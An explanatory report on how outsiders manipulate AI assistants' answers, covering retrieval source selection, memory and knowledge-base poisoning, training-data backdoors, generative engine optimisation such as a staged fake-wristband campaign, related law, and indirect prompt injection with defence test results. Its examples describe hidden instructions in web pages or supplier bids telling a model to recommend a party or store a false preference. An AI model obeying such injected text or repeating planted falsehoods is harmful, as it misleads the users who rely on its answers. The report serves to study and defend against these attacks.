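# How outsiders can manipulate the AI-generated answers that organisations use

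## How an AI assistant at work builds an answer

An AI assistant at work uses a language model to answer staff questions, often after reading documents or web pages. Employees ask it to compare products, check rules and summarise correspondence, and they increasingly act on its answers. Much of the material behind an answer comes from people outside the organisation, who write the web pages, send the e-mails and submit the tender documents. Some of them have a stake in the answer. Researchers and security bodies have described several ways such a person can change it, each of which acts on a particular part of the system.

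Suppose a purchasing manager at a food company has bids for packaging film from three suppliers, A, B and C, and asks the company's assistant which one to choose.

### The model and what goes into it

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The answer depends on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. In the first and largest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text called the training corpus.

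*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual training sequence. Developers first train the model on a large quantity of low-quality raw internet text, then on a much smaller set of good answers. People then compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. The taxonomy cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens of training data. To approach that amount, developers scrape text from across the public web. After training, the parameters stay fixed until developers train the model again, so whatever it "knows" about A, B and C dates from when the training text was collected.

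A prompt is the text that the model receives for one answer. The user's question is often the smallest part of it. The vendor or the organisation puts standing instructions (the system prompt) before the question, and the software adds earlier turns of the conversation, stored notes and documents. All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. An illustration in the NIST taxonomy shows a financial assistant with a single context that contains an instruction to be concise, a question about a company's income, the reply, a follow-up question and two company documents.

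The model receives data and instructions through the same channel, with no separate input for text that it should process but never follow. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these systems' weaknesses to this lack of separation.

### One question, step by step

Assistants that search the web or the company's files use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they first find relevant documents and then give them to the model to use in its answer. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence for web search. A search of internal files works similarly.

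The assistant first rewrites the manager's question as search queries. A search engine can't do much with a question like "which of the three should we go with?", so the assistant searches for specifics such as A's delivery record or B's food-safety certificates.

In the next step, retrieval, some queries go to a web search service and others go to the knowledge base, the organisation's own searchable store of documents, including contracts, delivery logs and the bids themselves. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, describes the standard form of this search. An encoder converts the query and every document into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are about similar things. A similarity function then scores each document's vector against the query's, and the system keeps the k documents with the highest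 scores.

A component called the reranker may then score the candidates again for relevance and credibility. If the system keeps five passages and the log of C's late deliveries comes sixth, the model writes its answer without that log, and nothing on the manager's screen shows that it was left out.

The model then receives the remaining passages, along with the instructions and the question, and generates an answer. For example, it might recommend B, with A as second choice, and give a paragraph of reasons.

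The citations come last, and they are a poor record of what shaped the answer. Earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues distinguish between retrieving, citing and using a page, and show that systems visit pages they never cite and draw unevenly on the pages they do cite. The number of links also varies, and can be more than a busy manager will open. In Liu and colleagues' own test of ten consumer platforms, the average ranged from 6.5 citations per question on Qwen to 52 on Grok.

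The recommendation of B therefore draws on very different sources. Training supplies general ideas about what makes a good supplier, and perhaps a faint association with each company's name. The web supplies news, reviews and the suppliers' own pages, and the knowledge base supplies the bids and delivery logs. Memory supplies what the assistant has stored from earlier conversations. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes memory as a user-specific database that normal conversation can change. If the manager once mentioned that short lead times matter most to her, that note may be in today's prompt, even if she doesn't remember saying it.

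### The answer as a function of five things

Tran and colleagues write the answer as y = F(q, R(q, D), P). The generator F produces the answer y from the question q, the documents R(q, D) that the system retrieves from a collection D, and the instruction prompt P. To trace outside influence it helps to give memory, the ranking score and the trained model their own symbols as well:

y = F(x, m, R; θ), where R is the set of k documents in D with the highest score s

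- x: the instructions and the question
- m: the stored memory
- D: the documents available, meaning public web pages and the organisation's own store
- s: the score that ranks those documents
- θ: the parameters of the trained model

A change in any of the five can change the recommendation, and the manager controls only part of x. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as part of the knowledge store. Memory should arguably be treated separately, because a stored note can enter the prompt long after the document it came from has dropped out of the search results.

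An outsider is someone who has no authorised access to the organisation's systems or to the model, but who can publish on the web or send material to the organisation. Liu and colleagues assumed a similar person in their experiments, a publisher who can register accounts and post through the normal interfaces but has no access to search indices, model weights, reranking logic or training data. Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker may have: control of training data, the ability to query the model, control of resources that the model reads at run time, and control of the model itself. The outsider has some control of those resources and, because developers scrape public pages, a weak and delayed influence on training data. An employee with a grudge or a thief with a stolen password is not an outsider. Supplier C is an outsider, even though its bid is in the knowledge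 base legitimately.

Even this limited access may be enough to manipulate the answer. Xu and colleagues write that an attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt".

One way to sort the routes is by what happens to the answer. In prompt injection, the model follows an instruction that its user or operator did not intend. The instruction may sit in D, for example in a PDF that C sent with its bid, but once the model reads it, it has the same effect as a line added to x. Memory poisoning plants an instruction or a false fact in m, which the assistant stores between conversations, so the change outlasts the conversation in which it happened.

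In other cases the outsider gets a source chosen without giving the assistant any instruction. Source selection covers the steps that decide which pages or documents an assistant reads, uses and cites. An outsider cannot edit the scoring formula, but the formula takes his page as input, so what he writes and where he posts it affect the page's value of s. Publishing a new page also adds an item to D, so this route usually changes both s and D.

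"Ranking" has two meanings here. The system ranks documents by their score s, and the answer ranks the options A, B and C. The second ranking happens inside F, where there may be no explicit score to inspect, but an outsider can still push an option up the list by changing what R contains.

The assistant may also treat a false document as evidence. If the document is in the store from which the assistant retrieves, this is called knowledge-base poisoning, and it changes the organisation's own part of D. Finally, outsiders may alter the model itself (θ) by getting material into a training corpus. This is called training-data poisoning, and it can create a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

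False pages on the public web count as source selection, and false documents in the organisation's own store count as knowledge-base poisoning, even though the model may treat the two in exactly the same way. They are separated because they differ in the access an attacker needs and in the remedy. Liu and colleagues note that research on poisoned RAG systems assumes an attacker who can write directly to the store, whereas the publisher they describe needs only an ordinary account on a public site. The organisation can delete a false memo from its store but cannot delete a page from somebody else's site. Once the organisation copies a web page into its store, the copy counts as part of the store.

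### One page with several effects

The scheme must cover material that does more than one thing. Suppose someone acting for C publishes a comparison of the three suppliers on a public site. The article falsely claims that A has lost its food-safety certificate. It also contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI systems to recommend C and remember it as the preferred supplier.

If the article lands among the top k documents, it becomes a chosen source and displaces another document. If the model takes the claim about the certificate as fact, it has treated a false document as evidence. C may then rise from third place to first in the ranking, and the answer alone may not show whether the false claim or the hidden line caused the change. If the hidden line did, this is prompt injection. If a note about C is saved to the assistant's memory, next month's question about cardboard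 boxes starts from a changed m, even if the search doesn't return the article. Developers may also eventually scrape the page into a training corpus, which could change θ, though this is much less certain.

These effects can occur separately. A model may ignore the hidden line and still repeat the claim about the certificate. The article may also shape the answer without being cited. Repeating the question with the hidden line removed would give some idea of how much of C's rise the line caused. The labels describe effects, so several can apply to a single page.

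The surveys handle this problem differently. Tran and colleagues observe that an injected document may serve as misleading evidence, provide context tied to a trigger, or carry an instruction. Xu and colleagues divide the system into six stages, from the external sources to the final response, and classify each attack by where the attacker first acts, with secondary labels for anything else the attack does. Under this rule, the article about the suppliers would presumably count as knowledge poisoning, because it is in place before retrieval begins, and the hidden line would get a secondary label.

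That makes the studies easy to count, but the counts can mislead. Among the 64 studies in their survey that mainly present attacks, Xu and colleagues put 42 under knowledge poisoning, 5 under manipulation of retrieval, 16 under extraction of private knowledge and only 1 under exploitation of retrieved text. But they say that five of the 42 also use retrieved text to deliver commands, get a model past its safety limits or make it refuse to answer. The totals are therefore a very misleading measure of how much researchers study hidden instructions. Sorting attacks by effect seems more useful for an organisation trying to work out what happened to a particular answer, while sorting them by stage is probably better for deciding where to put a filter.

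### The same routes in three public taxonomies

Security teams will meet these routes under other names. Besides the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS, they are most likely to know the Top 10 for applications built on language models, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026). Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists the current ten in rank order. OWASP's entry for memory is in a separate list for agentic applications, which take actions as well as answer.

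| Route | What changes | NIST index, from Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP | ATLAS, from MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through material the model reads | acts as part of x | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | Prompt injection (no. 1) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| Memory poisoning | m | no entry of its own | Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06, agentic list) | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) |
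| Source selection and ranking | value of s, public part of D | no entry | no category of that name | nearest: Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | the organisation's part of D | no entry of its own | nearest by name: Vector and embedding weaknesses (no. 9) | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
| Training-data poisoning | θ | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013), Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Data and model poisoning (no. 5) | Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059), among others |

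The frameworks' names for these attacks do not match exactly. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* page covers both false information and injected instructions, so it classifies attacks by where the material is placed rather than by how it affects the answer. Two security teams could therefore describe the same incident correctly but label it differently. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) helps translate between frameworks by linking 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 of them, including NIST's and ATLAS. NIST has noted an error on one page of Vassilev and colleagues' index, so anyone copying its ID numbers should look for a corrected version.

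Attack taxonomies cover source selection and ranking the least. Retrieval Content Crafting comes close, but MITRE's definition requires the content to get into the victim's database, and an article that a search engine finds on someone else's site fits that definition poorly. Ordinary publishing on a public site involves no break-in and often no falsehood, which may be why the taxonomies barely mention it.

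## When influence on an answer counts as manipulation

Most of the pages an assistant reads were written to influence readers. Supplier C may praise its own packaging film and hope that the purchasing manager's assistant repeats the praise. A definition of manipulation has to exclude some of these efforts, or it would cover most of commerce, but it also has to include more than break-ins, because nearly everything an outsider does falls short of one.

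### Four tests and a definition

Four tests help to draw the line:

- Falsity: is the content untrue, or does it come from a person who does not exist?
- Concealment: does the outsider hide where the content comes from or what it is for?
- Bypass: does the influence work only because the user cannot weigh it? To check, imagine that the manager knew everything the outsider knows about the content. If it would then lose its pull, it got past her judgement.
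- Harm: does the answer serve the user's own purpose less well than the one she would otherwise have received?

An outsider manipulates an answer when he deliberately changes it, either with content he does not believe or by hiding the content's origin or purpose, and the change depends on the user not knowing this.

Harm measures how serious a case of manipulation is, but the definition doesn't require it. Suppose a hidden line makes the assistant recommend C, and C happens to have the best bid. The manager loses nothing this time, but C still made the choice for her. If the definition required harm, she would also have to prove what the assistant would have answered otherwise, which is often impossible.

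Falsity alone is also a poor test, because an instruction to recommend C is neither true nor false, and a paid review can be entirely accurate. The test has supporters, including Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor interviewed for Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), who thinks the only core question is whether the information is untrue. It is easy to apply and catches invented rankings.

Lawyers writing on the subject mostly use several criteria. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, consider whether the content is true, whether it is spread properly, whether people can recognise it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms competition. Ge (2026), in *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制*, proposes truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Both lists are close to the four tests above, but they are meant for judging legality, and manipulative conduct can be legal.

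The definition excludes several things that resemble manipulation. If the assistant confuses A's delivery record with another company's, that is model error, because no outsider set out to cause it. A labelled advertisement is meant to sway the manager, but the label lets her discount it. Search engine optimisation (SEO), which means improving a page so that search engines rank it higher, is manipulation only when it relies on deceit or concealment. Open advocacy, such as a trade association's case for recyclable film, is not manipulation because the author and the aim are visible.

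An assistant can drop the advertising label or the author's name when it summarises a page. This misleads the reader even though the advertiser hid nothing. The fault lies with the assistant, unless the advertiser was counting on the label to disappear.

### Hard cases

| Case | False? | Hidden by the outsider? | Bypasses judgement? | Worse answer? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate product page written to be easily quoted | no | no | no | seldom | no |
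| True article that conceals its sponsor | no | yes | if the sponsor's name would change its weight | possibly | usually |
| Invented customer reviews | yes | yes | yes | usually | yes |
| State outlet publishing under its own name | sometimes | no | if it knowingly publishes falsehoods | possibly | only if it knowingly publishes falsehoods |
| Sincere author who is wrong | yes | no | no | yes | no |

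C's product page passes even if C rewrote every heading so that a language model could quote it. The manager wouldn't mind if she learned of this, because the figures would be just as good a reason to buy as before. The sincere author also passes, but because he has no private knowledge that would make her discount his article. The bad answer is therefore an ordinary error, even though it may harm her as much as a lie would.

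It is harder to decide whether a concealed sponsor's influence counts as manipulation. Suppose C secretly pays for a comparison of packaging films in which every sentence is true, but which covers only the properties where C does well. Chen and Zhu discuss content like this, which is not plainly false but gives a one-sided picture through selection and repetition. They would examine whether the conduct amounts to deceptive interference or systematic misleading.

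Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a commercial version. According to an executive in the trade, listed companies, their public relations firms and specialist vendors meet before earnings releases to shape what AI services will tell investors. The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the tailored account. The guarantee is a sales claim, but it shows what clients are paying for. An investor who knew of the arrangement would surely read the answer differently.

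A state outlet that publishes under its own name is engaged in advocacy rather than manipulation, however slanted its coverage. If an AI assistant attributes the outlet's claims to "analysts", the user isn't warned that they come from a state outlet, and the assistant's developer should fix that. If the outlet publishes claims it knows are false, using its own name doesn't excuse it.

Companies that rank themselves are a borderline case. *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025) reports that ChatGPT described an American search-marketing agency as "frequently ranked No. 1" in its field. The source was the agency's own website, which had roughly 70 pages arguing that it was superior in different industries. The pages did not hide who wrote them, but ChatGPT's answer made the agency's claim about itself sound like an independent assessment. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the agency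 believes its own ranking and whether it was relying on the answer to make its claim sound independent.

Publishing a page that ranks your own brand first can also backfire. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports a consultant's test of 100 queries about business software. In the test, 83% of the Google AI answers that cited such a page left that brand out of the recommendation. The consultant works with companies that Google has penalised, so she has a stake in the subject.

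### The wristband on Chinese television

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing content so that AI-generated answers mention or cite it more often. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual consumer-rights gala to expose sellers who do this with invented material.

China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes the main demonstration, in which an industry insider made up a health wristband at CCTV's request. He called it the Apollo-9, and its supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing". Using software sold openly on a Chinese shopping platform, he produced specifications, reviews by fictional customers and praise from experts who did not exist. According to Caixin Global, the output was just over ten articles. A popular chatbot was soon recommending the wristband, and three days later several services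 were recommending it.

Beijing Youth Daily adds that the recommendation came in reply to a general request for a health wristband, so the invented product took a place on the list that a real one could have had. The case fails all four tests. However, it was a staged demonstration, and the accounts give no count of failed attempts, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. In a similar case in the United States, a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real ones, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026).

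Providers operated openly. Three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to reporting that China Media Project cites. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. The founder of another said that "every business loves it" and that they all hoped their competitors would not use it.

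In June, Beijing Youth Daily's reporters found that the business had never stopped and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Providers who used to offer to influence a model's answers now spoke of "source management" and of making models' knowledge of a brand more accurate. Delivery was still tested in much the same way, by asking the AI service a question before and after the campaign to see whether the brand had appeared.

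A case in Beijing that month showed that such a campaign may involve little checking. National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的* (2026) reports that the market regulator in Chaoyang district fined a GEO firm 50,000 yuan. The firm had displayed six worthless honorary plaques and published an invented AI search result that gave it a score of 99.6 and a market share of 49%. Its contracts promised clients a top-three or top-five position, and it used AI tools to write promotional articles for them and paid intermediaries to place the articles. It did not check whether the articles were true. A firm that does not check its claims cannot be said to believe them, so the definition covers it even where a claim is correct. The firm apologised, and said that the case concerned only its own publicity and that no client had suffered.

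### One word for too many things

After the broadcast, Chinese media and officials called all of this "AI poisoning". Lian Yunbo, an engineer who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Beijing Youth Daily that he advised against treating every case as the same. The cases may look alike to the public, but an investigator must first establish whether the problem arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer. In his view, most cases involve somebody tampering with the material the model gathers, not with what it has learned.

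In the notation used earlier, he is asking whether the outsider changed θ, the parameters of the trained model, or D, the documents available to it. The wristband case almost certainly involved a change to D, because a few days is too short for several commercial models to be trained on new articles and released. The distinction also affects the remedy, because removing the articles can correct an answer that depends on retrieval but does not change a model already trained on them.

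Press coverage can easily confuse the categories. After describing flooded search results, Caixin Global cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that 250 malicious documents can skew a model, but that finding concerns training data. China Media Project describes the trade as "embedding hidden instructions", although the wristband demonstration it then recounts relied on fake articles.

China Media Project also objects to the word "poisoning" on political grounds. It argues that the word fits a long official habit of describing new media as contamination that only the state can cure, and that the state itself builds political bias into Chinese models. A government that can dictate terms to developers is not an outsider as this report uses the term, so its influence needs a separate analysis.

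### Is GEO ordinary marketing?

The industry says it is responding to a change in how people buy. Deloitte's *The GEO Methodology* warns companies that a brand missing from AI answers is "effectively invisible" to a growing segment of enterprise buyers. *2026年GEO行业专题研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese market research firm iResearch, describes the abuses shown on television as isolated disorder in a young industry and says the exposure will help clean it up. In its survey of 1,192 people, 44.0% used AI as their core tool for researching purchases and 44.6% used it as a supplement.

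Fairness is another argument for allowing some influence. An executive at a digital-media trade body told Beijing Youth Daily that many clients for generative engine optimisation (GEO) are small or new brands that cannot afford large advertising campaigns and are unlikely to be picked up by AI services without help. A company may also use GEO defensively, because an assistant may describe it from outdated or mistaken sources. Practitioners distinguish "white-hat" GEO, which makes good and accurate material easier to find, from "black-hat" GEO, which uses false or junk content.

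Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company may publish true statements about its products and try to get people to find them.
2. SEO does this for search results, and it is lawful and accepted within limits.
3. GEO does the same thing for AI answers.
4. A user who doubts an answer can open its sources.
5. GEO is therefore ordinary marketing, and existing law can deal with the liars.

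Critics accept much of this. Chen and Zhu write that normal GEO is not in itself illegal, and that frequent publication alone proves nothing. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, also say that GEO is not inherently harmful. They say that benign and malicious practitioners both want visibility, but the benign ones accept that their content must be truthful and verifiable.

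Wen and colleagues object mainly to the lack of disclosure in step 3. A search page can put paid results in labelled slots, but GEO places promotion inside the reviews, forum posts and reference pages that the model uses as evidence, so it reaches the user as part of the reasoning. They add that this can reward companies that hide their commercial motive over those that advertise openly.

Opponents of labelling reply that labels on answers would be unreliable. A broad rule would mark innocent content, and a label can lower trust in true statements. Wen and colleagues therefore propose a narrow trigger, such as affiliate links or the markup that web publishers use for sponsored links. This would reduce false alarms, but it would miss the sponsors who cause the problem, because they leave no such trace.

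Concentration is a problem for step 4. Users who open the sources still can't see what the system left out, such as the log of C's late deliveries in the earlier example. A small change in score can also push a source over the cut-off and alter the answer for many users at once. Wen and colleagues put 30 pairs of equivalent questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models and found that minor rewording changed which sites the models cited. With the Gemini models, this happened for every pair.

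This small test of wording doesn't show that anyone can exploit the instability reliably. The instability may even undermine the sellers' claims. Gu (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, points out that the answer can change with the model, the phrasing or the account, so a provider who promises a fixed position is selling an unproven probability. The client may then be a victim of the trade as well.

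The remaining objection is that buyers may be harmed. Even if every page is accurate, the manager's shortlist may reflect which suppliers paid for visibility. All advertising has this effect to some degree, and a small supplier with a good product may gain from it. But the executive who described the small brands also said that makers of health products, therapeutic devices and cosmetics are especially keen to pay for visibility, because margins are high and industry standards immature. Buyers in those markets have difficulty checking claims.

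The argument seems sound for accurate content with a visible author, which covers much of what "white-hat" practitioners say they do. It fails for content with a hidden sponsor, because ordinary marketing is supposed to be recognisable as marketing. Better filters would not solve this problem. Wen and colleagues note that technical defences mainly remove false or malicious text, while commercial optimisation often uses accurate text that breaks no platform rule.

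### Search engines' rules

Google's web search policy defines spam as techniques "used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and now lists attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Search as an example. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google made this clarification on 15 May 2026, and it extended existing rules without adding new ones.

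The policy is broader than the definition above in one respect, because content can break it without being false or misleading anyone. Google prohibits text that only machines are meant to see, pages mass-produced to gain rank, and paid links that lack the proper markup. It also acts against third-party content placed on a respected site mainly to benefit from that site's standing. Google considers disclosure when it reviews such content, so an openly commercial coupon section with a named responsible publisher is probably safe, but an unsigned sales article with no commercial notice probably is not. Within the European Economic Area, Google applies no manual penalty under the rule on third-party content and may instead rank that part of the site separately.

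According to Rijo, Google told publishers on 1 October that checking AI-generated content by hand before publication is "critical". Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that in the same month Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps.

As a penalty, Google ranks the site lower or removes it from its results. This protects the purchasing manager only if her assistant searches through Google or a service with similar rules, and it does not affect copies already in the company's own store.

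### The law in China and elsewhere

China has no statute on GEO. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, published by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, lists the existing laws that apply. The Advertising Law prohibits false claims and requires advertisements to be identifiable, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers conduct that distorts competition, and the Consumer Rights Protection Law gives buyers a right to truthful information. Rules from 2022 and 2023 add duties for providers of recommendation algorithms and public AI services.

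On 30 April, after the broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a four-month campaign against AI abuses. The campaign covers data poisoning, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). On 3 June the market regulator issued a guide to advertisements that cite outside data or rankings. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, explain that it targets companies that invent a tiny category to be "number one" in it. A company can no longer rely on the usual exemption for such a claim if the claim covers a region smaller than a province or a category narrower than the standard industry classification.

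Fines have been small. IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that a Shenzhen provider was fined 50,000 yuan, the same as the Beijing firm, for inventing industry scores and posting them on several platforms so that AI services would cite them. According to Caixin Global, a quarter's investor-focused GEO costs about the same, so the fine may not deter anybody.

The proof a regulator needs depends on the charge. Chen and Zhu explain that a regulator can punish an invented ranking as false publicity without showing that any AI service repeated it or that any customer believed it. A charge of disrupting an AI service by technical means would require much more evidence, such as repeated tests over time and records of what the provider published. A company that orders or knowingly tolerates false claims would normally bear the main responsibility, though the provider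 can also be liable.

Wen and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission requires clear labels on paid advertisements, and they want it to extend that principle to AI answers. The commission's 2024 rule on consumer reviews prohibits reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, treats false consumer reviews and undisclosed paid editorial content as unfair in all circumstances. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive.

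These rules apply to the review or article itself, so a fake review is unlawful whether or not an assistant ever reads it. The EU and UK bans protect only consumers, however, so a manager who buys packaging film for a company has to rely on more general rules against misleading advertising between businesses, which contain no comparable list of banned practices.

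## Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads or remembers

Outsiders can change an answer by posting an invented review whose claims the model repeats. They can also place a command for the model where the assistant will read it. If the model follows the command, the answer changes without anyone having to believe a false claim.

### Prompt injection and its neighbours

The term "prompt injection" for such commands dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then trust the reply as if a firm boundary separated the two.

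In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the assistant. For example, a customer might tell a company's support chatbot to ignore the company's rules and promise a refund. In the indirect form, the text is in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page, an e-mail or an attachment. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the classic account of this form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), pointing out that an attacker without direct access to the model can put text where an application will fetch it.

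In the NCSC's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in his CV for the system to approve him for interview. Supplier C could hide a similar instruction in its bid for the packaging contract.

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model produces something its safety rules forbid. Jailbreaking and injection often occur together. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the term for wording that helps injected text get past a model's safeguards. But the hidden line in C's bid works as an injection without a jailbreak, because recommending C breaks no safety rule. A user who talks a model into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it with no third party involved.

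A merely false document is not an injection either, because it makes false claims rather than giving the model instructions. Some texts do a bit of both. In one of Unit 42's cases, a site imitates a well-known betting platform, and a visible line in the footer presents the site as the only trustworthy source. Unit 42 counts this as an injection, but the line could equally be read as an ordinary false advertisement.

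### Why nobody has fixed it

SQL injection is an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless programmer may insert a visitor's form input directly into a query. A visitor who types SQL into the form can then make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

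He doubts that prompt injection will go the same way. Spelled out, his reasoning is roughly this:

1. A model receives its instructions and the outside material as one stream of text.
2. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. It only predicts the next token from everything so far.
3. Whether it acts on a given sentence therefore depends on tendencies from its training, and these have exceptions.
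4. An outsider can reword a command endlessly until he hits an exception.
5. Some injected text will therefore get through, whatever developers do.

He says there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem properly. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a problem one solves and then moves on from.

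Developers have addressed the first premise by marking untrusted text. They wrap it in special tags and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. The tags are ordinary tokens, so they don't create a second channel, but they can help a great deal. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this defence against documents they had written to make an assistant store a false memory. Without a defence, the documents succeeded in more than 99% of trials on both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Strict marking cut this to 4.6% on GPT-5.5 but only to 69.6% on GPT-5.4, so its effectiveness seems to depend on how reliably the model treats marked text as data.

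That readiness comes from training. Developers teach models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above any document. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to fool in the same experiment. On the goals that involved actions, it resisted fairly well even after the researchers replaced the setup around it with another provider's, which suggests that its resistance comes partly from its training. The documents still planted 64.2% of their false preferences and beliefs in it when it had no added defence.

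The second premise also looks too strong as a description of a model's internal workings. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish documents with injected text from clean ones, using the internal activity of six models. The best scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore differs when a document contains injected text, yet the models often act on that text anyway. A human clerk also reads both orders and data by eye, and a good clerk seldom follows orders printed in a supplier's brochure. Because instructions and data share a channel, there is no guarantee that a model will never follow injected text, but the shared channel doesn't determine how often it will, and that rate could become very low.

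Filters are meant to catch hidden instructions before the model reads them. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Such lists also raise false alarms. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post from the security company Forcepoint, Sewani points out that articles explaining injection contain the same phrases, so a simple filter would block much of what a security team reads.

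How much the fourth premise helps an attacker depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to harden the system prompt, which cut the attack's success rate on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. When they let the attack adapt to the hardened prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed at zero even after the attack adapted. A more patient attacker might have done better, but repeated rewording evidently doesn't succeed quickly against every model.

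The NCSC advises accepting the conclusion and limiting the damage. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that reads mail from strangers should have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use. Ordinary software should enforce this, because an outsider can't override it by putting instructions in an email.

This works better for actions than for answers. If the manager wants a comparison of three bids, the answer has to depend on what the bids contain, including C's. Her company could still limit the effect by having the model read each bid separately and fill in fixed fields for price and delivery time, then using a spreadsheet to compare them. A hidden line in C's bid could then spoil C's entries but not A's.

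### How well current models resist

A success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts the attacker made and whether the attacker was adaptive (changing the text in response to failures) or fixed (using the same text throughout).

Anthropic publishes figures of this kind in its models' system cards. VentureBeat reports those for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports those for Claude Fable 5, from June. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an independent test of fixed attacks. They took 100 injected texts from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model every page in four formats. They checked the replies from all 5,200 runs by hand.

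| Task and model | Attacker | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | repeats the attack | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer, Opus 4.6, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | repeats the attack | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | repeats the attack | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | repeats the attack | 200 | 57.1% |
| Writing code, Fable 5 (Digital Applied) | adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
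| Summarising pages, closed models (Khodayari and colleagues) | fixed | 1 | 0.6% |
| Summarising plain text, small open models (Khodayari and colleagues) | fixed | 1 | 8.0% |

The same model's breach rate ranges from 0% to 78.6% depending on what it is doing, so a single figure for "resistance" is close to useless. Repeated attempts also matter, though less than they would if each were independent. The computer-operating agent was breached in 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With independent attempts, a breach within 200 would be practically certain, so some of the test scenarios evidently resisted every attempt.

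Fable 5's rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The meaning of the 0.41% depends on whether Anthropic divided by attempts or by scenarios. If 0.41% of single attempts succeed, an attacker with 200 tries could get through in up to 56% of scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the coding agent is close to safe from this kind of attack.

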